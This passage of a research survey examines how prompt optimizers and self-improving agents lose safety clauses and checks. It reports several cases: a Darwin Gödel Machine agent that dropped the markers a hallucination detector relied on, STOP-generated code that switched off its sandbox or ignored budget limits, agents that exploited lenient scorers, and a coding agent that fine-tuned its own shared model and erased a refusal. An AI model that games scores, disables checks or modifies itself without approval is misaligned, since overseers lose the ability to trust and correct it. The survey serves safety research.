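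Random acceptance doesn't remove every influence of the score. The optimizer model still reads the failed runs, so it may notice that six of them stopped at the same question and delete the clause deliberately. Combining the two sets of jobs with the two ways of accepting candidates separates this from selection:

| | No job requires a deletion | Six jobs require a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Random acceptance | Loss through rewriting alone | Also deletions prompted by the failed runs |
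| Acceptance by score | Loss through rewriting, including omissions bundled with useful edits | Also selection for the points that the deletion gains |

If the clause disappears equally often in all four conditions, neglect is enough to explain the loss. Selection is responsible if the clause disappears more often only in the bottom-right condition.

Such an experiment needs many runs, because random drift also removes clauses that don't reduce task reward. If clauses survive 20 rounds at the rates calculated earlier for one deletion in ten edits, an experimenter would need about 60 runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a ten-point reduction in reward at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting the effect of a two-point reduction would take more than 500 runs in each condition.

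An experimenter who keeps the rejected candidates can count separately how often the optimizer model proposes dropping the clause and how often the program accepts such a proposal. They can also put the clause back into an accepted candidate and score it again to see whether the omission helped the candidate get accepted or merely accompanied better advice.

When accumulated notes outweigh a clause, the clause is still in the prompt, so a different check is needed. The experimenter can remove the notes and repeat the binding cases. If the agent starts obeying the clause again, the notes were the cause. The experimenter can then save notes from randomly chosen runs, instead of only from successful ones, to measure how much of the effect depends on rewarding success.

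## What prompt optimizers did to safety in experiments

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* kept the prompt optimizer, TextGrad, fixed and changed only the score to see whether safety changed with it. GPT-4.1 both rewrote the system prompt and answered requests. Each run started from the single line "You are a helpful assistant" and lasted 50 steps. All the requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The experiment used 100 of them to optimize the prompt, ten at a time, and another 300 to measure the harmful-compliance rate.

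In the first run, the score was the helpfulness rating from a reward model, a model that grades answers. The second run used the same model's correctness rating. The third used a different reward model, which the paper treats as a purer measure of helpfulness.

| Score | Harmful compliance at the start | Highest rate at any later step | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | 7% | 5% | −2 |
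| Correctness | 8% | 27% | +18 |
| Purer helpfulness | 8% | 24% | +16 |

(The changes come from unrounded rates.) With the general helpfulness score, even the least safe later prompt was 2 points safer than the original line. After the first batch of harmful requests, the optimizer model wrote a prompt that prioritized safety, although it was told only to raise helpfulness. According to the paper, this helpfulness rating includes a judgment about safety, so a refusal can score well. A refusal presumably scores lower when the rating is for correctness.

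The comparison supports this explanation because all three runs used the same models, requests and starting prompt. GPT-4.1's safety training may explain why it wrote safety text at all, but not the difference between the scores. In ordinary use, the score is usually closer to correctness. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, a survey by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), found that most methods optimize performance on a specific task.

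The reported figure is a maximum over 50 steps, which exaggerates any increase. If the true rate had stayed at 8 percent and each step had used a fresh sample of 300 requests, the highest of the 50 measurements would still have averaged about 3.5 points above the true rate. Increases of 16 and 18 points are much too large to be explained this way, but the prompt at the last step may have been safer than the worst one. The experimenters ran each condition only once and with one model.

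A more important limit is that the starting prompt contained no safety clause, so the study shows an optimizer adding text that makes a model more compliant, not removing a rule. Every training request was also harmful, so a score that ignored safety directly rewarded harmful answers, whereas most developers optimize on harmless tasks.

Optimizing for harmless tasks can also reduce refusals. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better sequences of model calls, on ordinary programming problems. After 20 rounds, the system's refusal rate for harmful coding requests had fallen from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and its harmful-compliance rate had risen from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. A more capable system would complete more harmful requests, but that doesn't explain why it refused fewer. The search started from a single step that generated an answer, so the behavior again changed without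 there being a safety clause to remove.

A small pilot suggests the same for prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. In *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?*, Ahamed (2026) tested agents built with DSPy, a framework that includes GEPA and MIPROv2. On the harder of two attacks, the unoptimized agent resisted 80 percent of the time and the optimized agents 60 to 73 percent, averaged over three runs. This evidence is weak, since each run used only five tasks and Ahamed withdrew a ranking of the optimizers when further runs failed to reproduce it. The unoptimized agent also completed none of its tasks, so it may have resisted attacks mainly because it did so little.

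### A rule that lowered the score

*SPLICE* put clauses into the starting prompt and checked what happened to them in every candidate prompt. The executor, the open model Gemma 3 27B, had to sort text snippets into five grades of sentiment. The prompt included seven clauses, among them a tool format, a ban on repeating the input and an instruction to resist prompt injection. Another rule required the model to pass any snippet that mentioned "film" or "movie" to a human reviewer instead of classifying it.

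This rule applied to 26 percent of the validation examples. The score counted only correct sentiment labels, so a prompt that obeyed the rule could reach at most 74 percent. None of the other clauses lowered the score. The experimenters ran the same optimizer in four ways, three times each:

| Treatment of the clauses | Candidates | Rule unchanged | Reworded | Deleted | Rule obeyed on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
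| Editable, in separate blocks | 336 | 6 | 107 | 223 | 0.0% |
| Editable, whole prompt as one block | 372 | 44 | 316 | 12 | 0.1% |
| Editable, with an instruction not to edit | 408 | 111 | 297 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Locked | 456 | 456 | 0 | 0 | 66.8% |

Before optimization, the model followed the rule on 96.5 percent of the test examples where it applied. Telling the optimizer model not to edit the clauses prevented deletions, but the optimizer still reworded the rule in most candidates, and with the final prompts the model almost never sent a snippet to a human. Searching a prompt for the rule's name would not have revealed this drop in compliance.

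Prompts with an editable rule scored about 10 points higher than those with a locked one. When the experimenters gave credit for correct referrals, the locked version led with 58.5 percent, and the others scored between 40 and 42. On snippets the rule didn't cover, the locked version was about as accurate as the one with separately editable blocks, so the higher score came almost entirely from breaking the rule.

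The other six clauses survived unchanged in every candidate, so simple neglect probably doesn't explain the loss of the one that lowered the score. Their survival also suggests that this optimizer's deletion rate for clauses that don't lower the score was close to zero, far below the one edit in ten assumed in the earlier survival calculation. The deletion rate for the clause that did lower it is harder to estimate, because candidates inherit text from their parents and a few early deletions could account for most of the 223.

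The experiment had no control that accepted candidates at random, so it can't show whether the cause was selection or deliberate removal by the optimizer model. The scoring would be the underlying cause in either case, because it counted every correct referral as a failure.

Although the rule's text was locked, the share of cases in which the model obeyed it fell by about 30 percentage points, so edits elsewhere in the prompt must have outweighed it. *SPLICE* does not identify which edits were responsible.

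The experimenters chose this rule because obeying it would lower the score. Several more natural clauses, such as a ban on writing out reasoning, raised accuracy when the model obeyed them. Another candidate, an instruction to abstain when uncertain, had no effect because the model ignored it. The study is strong evidence, for one task and one executor model, that an optimizer will remove a rule that lowers the score by up to 26 points. It does not show how common such rules are.

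### Requirements that cost nothing on the test

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested instructions that interfere less with the task. They committed their hypotheses and methods to a code repository before the main runs, then used GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad to improve prompts for answering questions about supplied passages. The score counted correct answers. The starting prompt also told the model to cite its sources, keep answers short, reply with only a single JSON object, and write "UNANSWERABLE" if the passages didn't contain enough information.

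The last requirement resembles a refusal condition. The training and validation sets contained only questions with answers, so the requirement never applied and obeying it did not reduce the task reward. The test set added questions without answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the edits.

Han and Kim's 200-token limit on answers inflated the apparent damage from optimization. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the model abstained correctly on 89.3 percent of the unanswerable questions with the starting prompt, but on only 22 to 58 percent with the optimized prompts, depending on the optimizer. The optimized prompts led the model to write out its reasoning first, so many answers reached the limit before the JSON object appeared. The checking program counted each of these as a violation of every requirement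 on content.

With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same prompts correctly abstained on 88 to 90 percent of those questions. Violations of the citation and length requirements also returned to about their original level or below. The key phrase of each requirement was still present in 61 of 63 cases. So the optimizers kept a refusal condition that validation never tested, which is evidence against the idea that optimization generally erodes unscored rules.

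The optimized prompts did weaken one requirement, the instruction to write only a JSON object. With the larger limit, 26 to 62 percent of their answers included reasoning before the object, compared with 3 percent for the original prompt, although the instruction remained in the prompt. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 19 percent to between 55 and 64 percent. Writing out the reasoning probably contributed to that gain, although Han and Kim did not test it separately. If it did, optimization weakened the requirement that lowered the score, as in *SPLICE*.

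The searches were short, with one to ten different prompts per run. Han and Kim estimate that they could have missed a rise in violations smaller than about 15 points. Their check for key phrases would also miss a clause that an optimizer had softened or contradicted. But the model's behavior on the unanswerable questions, which is better evidence than the wording, barely changed.

### Credential rules under GEPA

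*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) tracked actual safety clauses through prompt optimization with GEPA. The agent worked in AppWorld with notes that contained login details for several apps. On some tasks, a note held another user's working password, which the agent didn't need. Of the four safeguards against misuse, one labeled each note with its owner. The other three told the agent to compare the login details with the requester's own, check the account after logging in, and never act on another person's account.

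So and colleagues ran GEPA three times with task success as the only score. It accepted 7 of 45 rewrites of the credential rules, about the same rate as for other edits, but none of the three final prompts weakened those rules. The agent never misused a credential in the final tests with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model used during optimization.

In two of the optimization runs, however, GEPA had rewritten the template for the notes to tell the agent to log in with "these exact credentials" whenever needed. When So and colleagues gave these two prompts to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, it misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original prompt. GEPA had left the safeguards unchanged, but its new instructions sometimes overrode them in the weaker model only. Three optimization runs and seven incidents are too few to estimate how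 often this happens.

GEPA is one of the optimizers that write such task-specific directions into prompts. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a five-line prompt to 195 lines, some of which listed output text that the test program checked for.

To study the acceptance step alone, So and colleagues also ran loops that proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard in every round. In AppWorld, the deletions barely changed the agent's true success rate, but a rule that kept whichever version solved more of 40 tasks accepted 48 percent of the deletions. Five of the six loops using that rule ended with an agent that misused credentials on more than 5 percent of the risky tasks. A rule that required a statistically significant improvement accepted 4 percent of the deletions, and none of its six loops reached that level of misuse.

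The significance test protected safeguards much less when they sharply reduced task success. In a simulated clean-up job, one safeguard was the duty to ask the owner before deleting an entry, which closely resembles the file agent's clause. With only three steps allowed per task, removing all four safeguards raised DeepSeek's success rate from 30 to 100 percent. With the significance test, 7 of 12 loops lost their protection, compared with 11 of 12 without it. Across DeepSeek and two GPT models, the test accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete the duty to ask while the other safeguards were still in place.

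These loops also confirm that a more precise test can more reliably remove a clause that lowers task success. In a version with four steps per task, So and colleagues controlled how much asking lowered success by having the owner sometimes not reply. When the drop was about 15 points, all six loops with 20 tasks per comparison stayed safe, but all six with 40 tasks lost their protection.

Under DeepSeek, either the owner labels or the comparison of login details was enough to prevent misuse, so deleting one caused almost no measurable harm while the other remained. The deletions mattered when So and colleagues took final prompts that were still safe under DeepSeek and ran them with Qwen3-30B. Prompts from loops without the significance test led to misuse in 30 percent of runs, compared with 0.4 percent for prompts from loops with it. Qwen relied mainly on the owner labels, which some of the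 prompts had lost.

Planted deletions show what an acceptance rule lets through, but not what an optimizer would propose. In 18 further loops, DeepSeek was asked to make the agent cheaper to run and could rewrite the text freely. It rarely deleted a whole safeguard and more often trimmed the checks inside one. Of ten accepted edits to safety text that So and colleagues retested on new tasks, seven relaxed a check. The request for lower running costs may have encouraged this, since the three GEPA runs had no such request and left the credential rules intact.

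### Customer-service agents

Customer-service agents often work under long written policies, so they would be a natural place to study the loss of clauses, but the usual benchmark penalizes policy violations in its score. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains that in τ-bench, which simulates retail and airline service, the policy is the agent's system prompt, and an agent that breaks any of its rules gets no reward, even if it does what the customer asked. Removing a needed rule would therefore tend to lower the score.

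*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reports an experiment on τ-bench's successor in which GEPA's final prompt included instructions to get explicit confirmation before changing the database when policy requires it, and not to transfer customers to a human merely because they ask if the agent can still resolve the issue under the policy. A final prompt alone doesn't show whether the optimizer preserved such instructions or wrote them.

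Some optimizers can't edit the policy. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lets the optimizer model write only a passage that the program appends to the airline agent's prompt. That passage could outweigh the policy but not delete it. No study appears to have tracked individual policy clauses in a customer-service agent through optimization.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026) counted violations instead of clauses. GEPA raised the share of available gains that a negotiation agent captured on test cases from 67 to 78 percent. The rate of critical violations fell from 0.69 percent to zero on validation cases but rose from 0.33 to 0.94 percent on test cases. Violations were so rare that both changes could be noise.

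## What self-improving coding agents did to their own checks

Suppose the file agent can edit its whole harness, including a function that halts every deletion until the user approves it and a script that counts the folders that end in the right state. If the agent deletes the function, its score rises because it finishes more jobs. If it alters the script to count unfinished folders as finished, its score also rises, but its work is no better. Altering the script is *reward hacking*, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the score. Repairing the script would erase that gain but not the gain from deleting the function. The argument about safety clauses concerns rules that lower real performance, like the one in the function.

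### Missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The first version had a fixed language model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20 percent for the first agent.

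In a separate experiment, the goal was to stop the agent from making up tool use. When its context grew very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling any tool. It once reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the harness put special markers in the log at every real tool call, and a function the agent couldn't see searched the model's own text for them. A marker there meant the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding made-up tool use and, once it had done that, another for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

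The run lasted 150 rounds. Agent 96 made real improvements and scored 1.67, or five of the six available points. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried various remedies, such as deleting made-up results from the model's text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, without solving the problem. It had been instructed not to change the markers, but it stopped writing them to the log and so bypassed the detector.

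The printed edit looks ordinary. The edited code still records the name, input and result of each tool call, but in a new format without the markers, and a comment describes the change as a switch to "structured format". The agent may have been tidying its code, since it couldn't see how the detector worked. The score didn't depend on the agent's intentions, and a program that returned the highest-scoring agent would have chosen agent 114 over agent 96.

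Zhang and colleagues say they observed the hack but don't explain what led them to it. Because the archive records every agent's ancestry and code changes, they could trace the perfect score to one edit. They give this one agent as an example and do not say whether others in the run did the same. They report that such hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the detecting functions, but they give no rates. Hiding these functions apparently reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

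This was reward hacking, because the gain would have disappeared if someone had restored the markers. The agent broke an explicit rule, but the rule protected the measurement and didn't stop the agent from doing its task well.

### The sandbox setting in the Self-Taught Optimizer

In an earlier study, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) measured how often a language model proposes to switch off a safety measure. They wrote a short program, the *improver*, that asks the model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code.

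For the safety test, the researchers added a sandbox, which limits what the generated code can do, and a setting in the improver's code that kept the sandbox on. GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 each wrote 10,000 new versions of the improver. A text search flagged any version that switched the setting off or contained a command that runs code directly. The researchers also tried adding a warning next to the setting not to change it.

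| Model | Flagged without the warning | Flagged with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The warning made no detectable difference to how often the models removed the sandbox. For GPT-4, the 95 percent interval for its effect runs from a drop of 0.14 percentage points to a rise of 0.22, so the warning is unlikely to have halved the rate. The reasons in the models' comments for removing the sandbox were harmless, usually efficiency.

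These figures describe single proposals, with no loop choosing among them. How much they matter in practice depends on how many proposals a loop considers and whether switching off the sandbox raises the score. Zelikman and colleagues did not measure the effect on the score. If a loop considers one proposal per round at GPT-4's rate, the sandbox has a 92 percent chance of staying on for 20 rounds, even if the loop accepts every proposal to switch it off. With ten proposals per round, or 200 in total, that chance falls to 43 percent if a version without the sandbox always wins.

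The text search could also miss other ways around the sandbox and flag harmless uses of the command. The two models date from 2023, and GPT-4 removed the sandbox more than three times as often as GPT-3.5, so there is little reason to expect the same rate from a current model.

### Limits that lowered the score

Another finding in the same paper is less precise but more relevant to the argument about safety clauses. The improver had a budget that limited how often it could call the model, how many answers it could request per call, and how often it could check a score. When nothing strictly enforced these limits, most generated programs obeyed them at first. But programs that ignored the limits performed better, so the improver ranked them higher. New versions of the improver also often left out the written limits, and the model described this omission as a simplification. At least one version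 tried to create a new copy of the model object with a larger budget.

This example shows every step of the argument. The limits reduced performance, rewrites dropped them, and programs that broke them scored higher. The gain was probably real, since more attempts give a program a better chance of finding good code, but the limits protected a budget rather than people or their data. Zelikman and colleagues reported no rates and did not separate the effect of selection from the model's tendency to shorten text.

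They responded by moving the limits from the improver's prompt into the description of the scoring function, which the improver received but did not edit. They acknowledge that the model may be less likely to use constraints that are separate from the code it is working on.

### An overseer that the agent could edit

The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) has a more substantial check. Another language model, the *overseer*, runs alongside the agent and reviews its progress every 30 seconds by default. If the agent gets stuck or strays from its task, the overseer can send it a message or, in serious cases, cancel it. The agent can edit the overseer along with the rest of its code.

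The best-scoring version did the next round of editing. Apart from a penalty for running out of time, its score was

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

where $p$ is the benchmark result between 0 and 1, $c$ the cost in dollars per problem and $t$ the time in seconds. If the overseer added one dollar to the cost of each problem, it would lower $U$ by 0.025, the same as a five-point drop in the benchmark result. It could still be worth keeping for the score alone, because an agent stuck in a loop wastes both time and money.

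Over 15 rounds, the share of SWE-bench problems solved rose from 17 percent to a peak of 53 percent. The discussion of the results describes new tools for editing files and finding code, but does not mention removal of the overseer. Robeyns and colleagues present the overseer and an interface for human monitoring as precautions. They also propose adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each version has to pass. Their experiment shows that a loop can leave a check open to editing and penalize its use, but it does not test whether the check would survive under those conditions.

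### Scoring and safeguards kept out of reach

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can also rewrite the procedure it uses to propose edits to itself. In the main experiments, it could not change how the program scored agents or chose parents. As precautions, the researchers ran generated code in isolated containers with limited resources and no general network access, and withheld the final test tasks from the agents. They warn that agents could game evaluations, and that hiding the test tasks doesn't stop an agent from gaming the scores used during training. The paper's safety discussion reports no case of an agent removing a safeguard.

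In a preliminary experiment, the agent could change how the program chose parent versions. The program initially chose them at random, and in all five runs the agents replaced this with rules that favored high scorers while still giving less-used versions a chance. This shows that an agent can introduce selection on task score into a loop that began without it. The average test score rose from 0.428 to 0.491 under the new rules, but the difference was not statistically significant.

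The agents also added a check on their own work. When predicting which research papers a conference would accept, one system predicted acceptance for 99 percent of them and was right only 49 percent of the time. Code the agent wrote to track its answers flagged the imbalance, and accuracy rose to 63 percent after the correction. Because this check improved the score, there was no selection pressure to remove it.

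Xu, whose agents edited their own harnesses without a validation set, likewise reports precautions against the removal of safety restrictions. The agents could not change the program that called the model and ran commands, and a separate check rejected edits to anything outside the harness. A script and other agents also looked for cheating in the evaluation runs and confirmed no cases. For deployed systems, Xu recommends reviewing the evolved code before using it.

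None of this is strong evidence that self-editing agents preserve checks, because the harnesses contained almost no checks to remove. Xu's 49-line starting harness didn't limit how long a command could run. The starting agent in *Hyperagents* was similarly simple, with one model call per task and two tools for editing its own code.

Xu's results do show how an edit can remove instructions by accident. GPT-5.6 Luna added a form of compaction that deleted old messages, which in some tasks included the user's requests. The agent then inspected its surroundings repeatedly because it no longer had the request. Luna treated the longer runs as useless repetition and, over three rounds, cut the retained history from 480,000 to 48,000 characters. The final harness scored 9.2 points below the original, so comparing scores would probably have stopped this change.

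Without a comparison, a harmful rule can also stay in place. GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of tasks in the GAIA2 benchmark impossible to complete. None of the old tasks replayed in that round happened to come from that category, and the benchmark score fell from 47 to 38.

### Gamed scorers in the Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that searches for solutions to problems in areas such as quantum computing and chip design. It can also propose changes to its own prompts, tools and skills. The agent cannot write to the part of the system that holds the scoring programs, hidden test data and spending limits, and the system rejects any edit that touches this part.

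The agent did not remove any of its own checks, but it had little opportunity to. Only one self-written change was graded, and the system rejected it. The change consisted of four pieces of advice, including to use the supplied checker and to distrust progress on a stand-in for the real score. It raised the agent's score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left a perfect score on another set unchanged. But it also doubled the running cost, and the system allowed an increase of at most 50%.

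The gain was small enough to be due to chance, so the rejection may have been right. The same cost limit would have rejected a safety check that doubled the running cost, however much harm it prevented.

Agents searching for solutions exploited lenient scoring programs four times. In one task, an agent had to build the smallest possible neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An earlier agent had found a network with five adjustable parameters. The later agent claimed its network needed only one, but it had rewritten the other four as constants in the code, which the scorer didn't count. In a search for planets in telescope data, an agent noticed that there was no cap on the credit for certain weak signals and submitted 279 of them.

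In both cases, the agents disclosed the exploit in their final message or notebook before anyone noticed it in the scores. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan reports that two scoring programs remained exploitable for a full iteration before a human fixed them. Across the 14 problems in the main analysis, 39 runs beat their starting solution, and eight of those runs owed all or part of the gain to a flawed scorer. No agent showed signs of having tried to escape its sandbox or read the hidden data, but nobody systematically checked the records for such attempts.

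Agents that wrote their own scoring programs could also make mistakes that didn't benefit them. In one run, an agent entered the scoring range backward, so a record-breaking solution would have scored lower than the existing record. Automatic validation and an audit by another agent both missed the mistake. The human operator had made the same error on another task but caught it before the search began.

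### How many cases fit the argument

Only one case in the six papers clearly involves selection against a rule that lowered performance, and that rule was a budget limit.

| System | What happened | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer, budget limits | Rewrites dropped the limits, and programs that ignored them scored better | Removal of a costly rule, but not a safety rule |
| Self-Taught Optimizer, sandbox | 0.42% of GPT-4's proposals bypassed it | Proposed removal of a safety measure, without selection |
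| Darwin Gödel Machine | One documented agent removed the detector's markers | Actual removal, reward hacking |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Human monitoring and an editable overseer | Precaution only |
| Hyperagents | Scoring kept out of the agent's reach | Precaution only |
| Multi-task harnesses | Safeguards kept outside the editable code | Precaution only |
| Infinity Machine | Agents exploited scorers four times | Reward hacking, without removal of the agent's own checks |

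None of the papers documents a loop that kept a version because that version lacked a safety rule. The permission checks in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* give more direct evidence about safety in self-edited code, because the experimenters tracked unauthorized actions from one version to the next.

The Darwin Gödel Machine case shows that an agent can disable a detector despite an explicit instruction and score higher for it, but not how often this happens. Dividing one documented agent by 150 rounds would give a misleading rate, because Zhang and colleagues do not say that it was the only one. A single early edit could also account for many affected versions, as in *SPLICE*.

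An agent like the one Robeyns and colleagues built would suit a proper test because it starts with an overseer that it is free to edit. An experimenter could run the self-improvement loop many times, with and without the penalty for time and money spent, and test after each round whether the overseer still stops an agent that strays from its task.

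## Whether the optimizer model's safety training holds it back

A loop can delete a safety clause only if the optimizer model proposes the deletion. That model has usually gone through safety training, in which developers reward it for being honest and avoiding harm, so it may be less likely to write a version without the clause, even if that version would score higher.

After reading the file agent's six failed jobs, the optimizer model could recognize that asking the user is a safeguard, leave that clause alone and try to raise the score another way. It could also add unrequested protection, such as an instruction to make a backup first. Or it could delete the clause, and the executor model's own training might still lead it to ask before deleting anything important. Each of these three kinds of restraint needs its own evidence. A model that readily writes about honesty and harm may still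 delete a particular rule, and we can't infer from either habit how an executor behaves once the rule is gone.

### How reliable the restraint would have to be

In the earlier survival calculation, a clause that lowered the score by ten points had a 14 percent chance of surviving 20 rounds if one edit in ten deleted it. If the optimizer model avoided nine out of ten of those deletions, the chance would rise to 83 percent, so even imperfect restraint could help a great deal. But as with the sandbox setting, drafting ten candidates per round would undo the gain, because the chance would fall back to 13 percent if a candidate without the clause always won.

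Adding safety text unasked could restore a clause that an earlier edit removed, a possibility that the survival formula left out. Let $d$ be the probability that an edit deletes the clause when it is present, $r$ the probability that an edit restores it when it is missing, and $w$ the probability that the version without it wins a comparison. Ignoring ties, the clause is present in the long run in a share of rounds equal to

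$$\pi = \frac{r\,(1-w)}{r\,(1-w) + d\,w}$$

If the optimizer model restores the clause as readily as it deletes it ($r = d$), and the program scores each version on a separate set of 100 tasks, the clause is present half the time when it doesn't affect the score, 38 percent of the time when it lowers the score by two points, and 5 percent when it lowers it by ten. When the clause lowers the score a lot, the program rejects most attempts to restore it because the prompt scores higher without it, which is also why the program accepted the deletion. Declining to delete the clause therefore does more to keep it in the prompt than a habit of adding safety text, because the program can only accept deletions that the optimizer proposes.

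### Models that write their own principles

The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment in which AI models edited the documents that define their guiding principles (Naam, 2026, *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*). Every model tested added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people more diligently from harm. The models also added rules that put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that created them.

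Naam's summary mentions no task score, and a model that writes "be more honest" into a statement of principles normally loses no points for it. By contrast, the file agent's optimizer model has six failures to fix and a way to remove them. Similarly, *SkillNEO* (2026) tells its skill editor in the prompt that an edit "is judged on one thing", whether the agent passes the task's tests more often. The rule about the company's interests also shows that the models were not simply preserving what they had been given. A model willing to improve its principles by its own judgment might also drop a rule that it considers pointless.

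*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports a similar experiment in more detail. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3 Pro, each started with an empty system prompt. In every round, the model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations it designed, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal. In others it was asked to make itself happier, or to create a better version of itself, with "better" left undefined. None of the 54 runs had an outside score.

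Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in a majority of every model's runs. Safety was among the values models most often added after the first prompt, which supports the idea that they write safety text unasked. Stroganov searched the 134 prompts from the 18 runs without an assigned goal for the vocabulary of deception, domination or power-seeking and found none. But the words "harm" or "harmful" appeared in only three of those runs, always in statements about refusing or avoiding harm. Explicit protection against harm was thus much less common than Naam's result might suggest, possibly because Stroganov's models began with a blank page.

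Stroganov also tracked words related to honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of these groups disappeared from the prompt after appearing in an earlier version. This count doesn't separate safety from the other three, and a model can drop a word while keeping the behavior. But it does show that a model can discard its own stated values without pressure from a task score.

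The models differed most in how often they left a prompt unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6 percent of its own drafts and stopped after an average of 2.8 versions, while GPT-4o rejected 3.6 percent and averaged 18 versions under a cap of 20. If every adopted version had a one-in-ten chance of losing a clause, the clause would survive three versions 73 percent of the time and 18 versions 15 percent of the time. In an ordinary prompt optimizer, the model can't limit changes in this way, because the program sets the number of rounds and keeps drafts based on their scores.

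The models also didn't test for losses very carefully. In the runs that asked for a better version, Claude Opus never reused a test question in a later round to check whether an earlier gain had survived, GPT-4o did so once in 531 conversations, and Grok-4 did so 37 times. Across 631 notes and explanations, no model mentioned that a difference between two versions might be noise.

### Values kept and instructions removed

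One of Stroganov's runs is directly relevant to what a careful model might do to a safety clause. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to make itself happier, began with a 269-word prompt, expanded it to 371 words, and then cut it to 188, 73, 50 and finally 8 words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Along the way, it removed the section on how to operate, then the qualifiers, and then the remaining advice on applying the values. It explained that values generate behavior and that instructions for implementing them are "overhead".

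Claude tested the 8-word prompt in more than 15 scenarios and found no loss of ability compared with the 50-word version. It may have been right about the behavior it tested, since much of that behavior comes from training and doesn't depend on the prompt. But by the same reasoning, "Ask the user before deleting any file" would count as overhead. A model could cut it while sincerely keeping "Take care with people's data", and the executor might then delete a file it judged unimportant. This was a single run under an unusual goal, and the model was deleting its own text, which it may do more freely than it would delete a developer's.

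Models asked to improve safety rules can make them too strict. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) found that language models tended to tighten limits and sometimes added constraints that the system's intended operating conditions didn't justify. Under a task score, those needless restrictions would be good candidates for deletion, and an optimizer removing them could also remove a necessary one.

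None of these experiments gave a model an existing prompt with a specific safety clause and counted how often the model proposed removing the clause. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) covers a similar subject, but it holds the value statements fixed to measure their effects. The best count is still from the Self-Taught Optimizer, in which a warning made no detectable difference to how often the models removed the sandbox. An experimenter could get a more relevant count by asking current models to shorten, improve or relax prompts that contain safety clauses, with and without failed runs to learn from.

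### A coding agent that replaced its own model

Safety training might also make an agent hesitate to make unapproved changes to itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, tests this with an open-weights model, whose parameters users can change. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that translated plain-language requests into a query language invented for the experiment. The application initially scored zero on this task.

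The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training. The agent identified the shared model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples), and installed the result. This replaced the model behind both the application and future copies of the agent.

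Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when neither the task nor the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. In further experiments, this kind of self-modification caused the model to absorb sensitive information it could later reproduce, and removed a refusal it had learned. Every service and agent that ran on the shared model inherited the changes.

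The experiment shows that safety training didn't reliably lead agents to stop and ask before making a far-reaching change to themselves. It doesn't show a model overriding a safety clause, because the agent had been asked for an outcome and Irregular describes no rule against reaching it by training. The role of the available fix also suggests that an optimizer model may leave a safety clause in a prompt alone until the failed runs offer no other way to gain points, which could be tested.

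The result is more worrying for the executor's restraint. Some models behave safely without a clause because of habits stored in their weights, but an agent with training tools can change those habits too, in both the executor and the optimizer model. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that if a revised version of the improvement process selects its own successors, guarantees established for the old version need checking again. An optimizer model that has been reluctant to delete safety clauses may therefore be replaced by one that deletes them more readily.

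### Agents that considered the safeguard and disabled it

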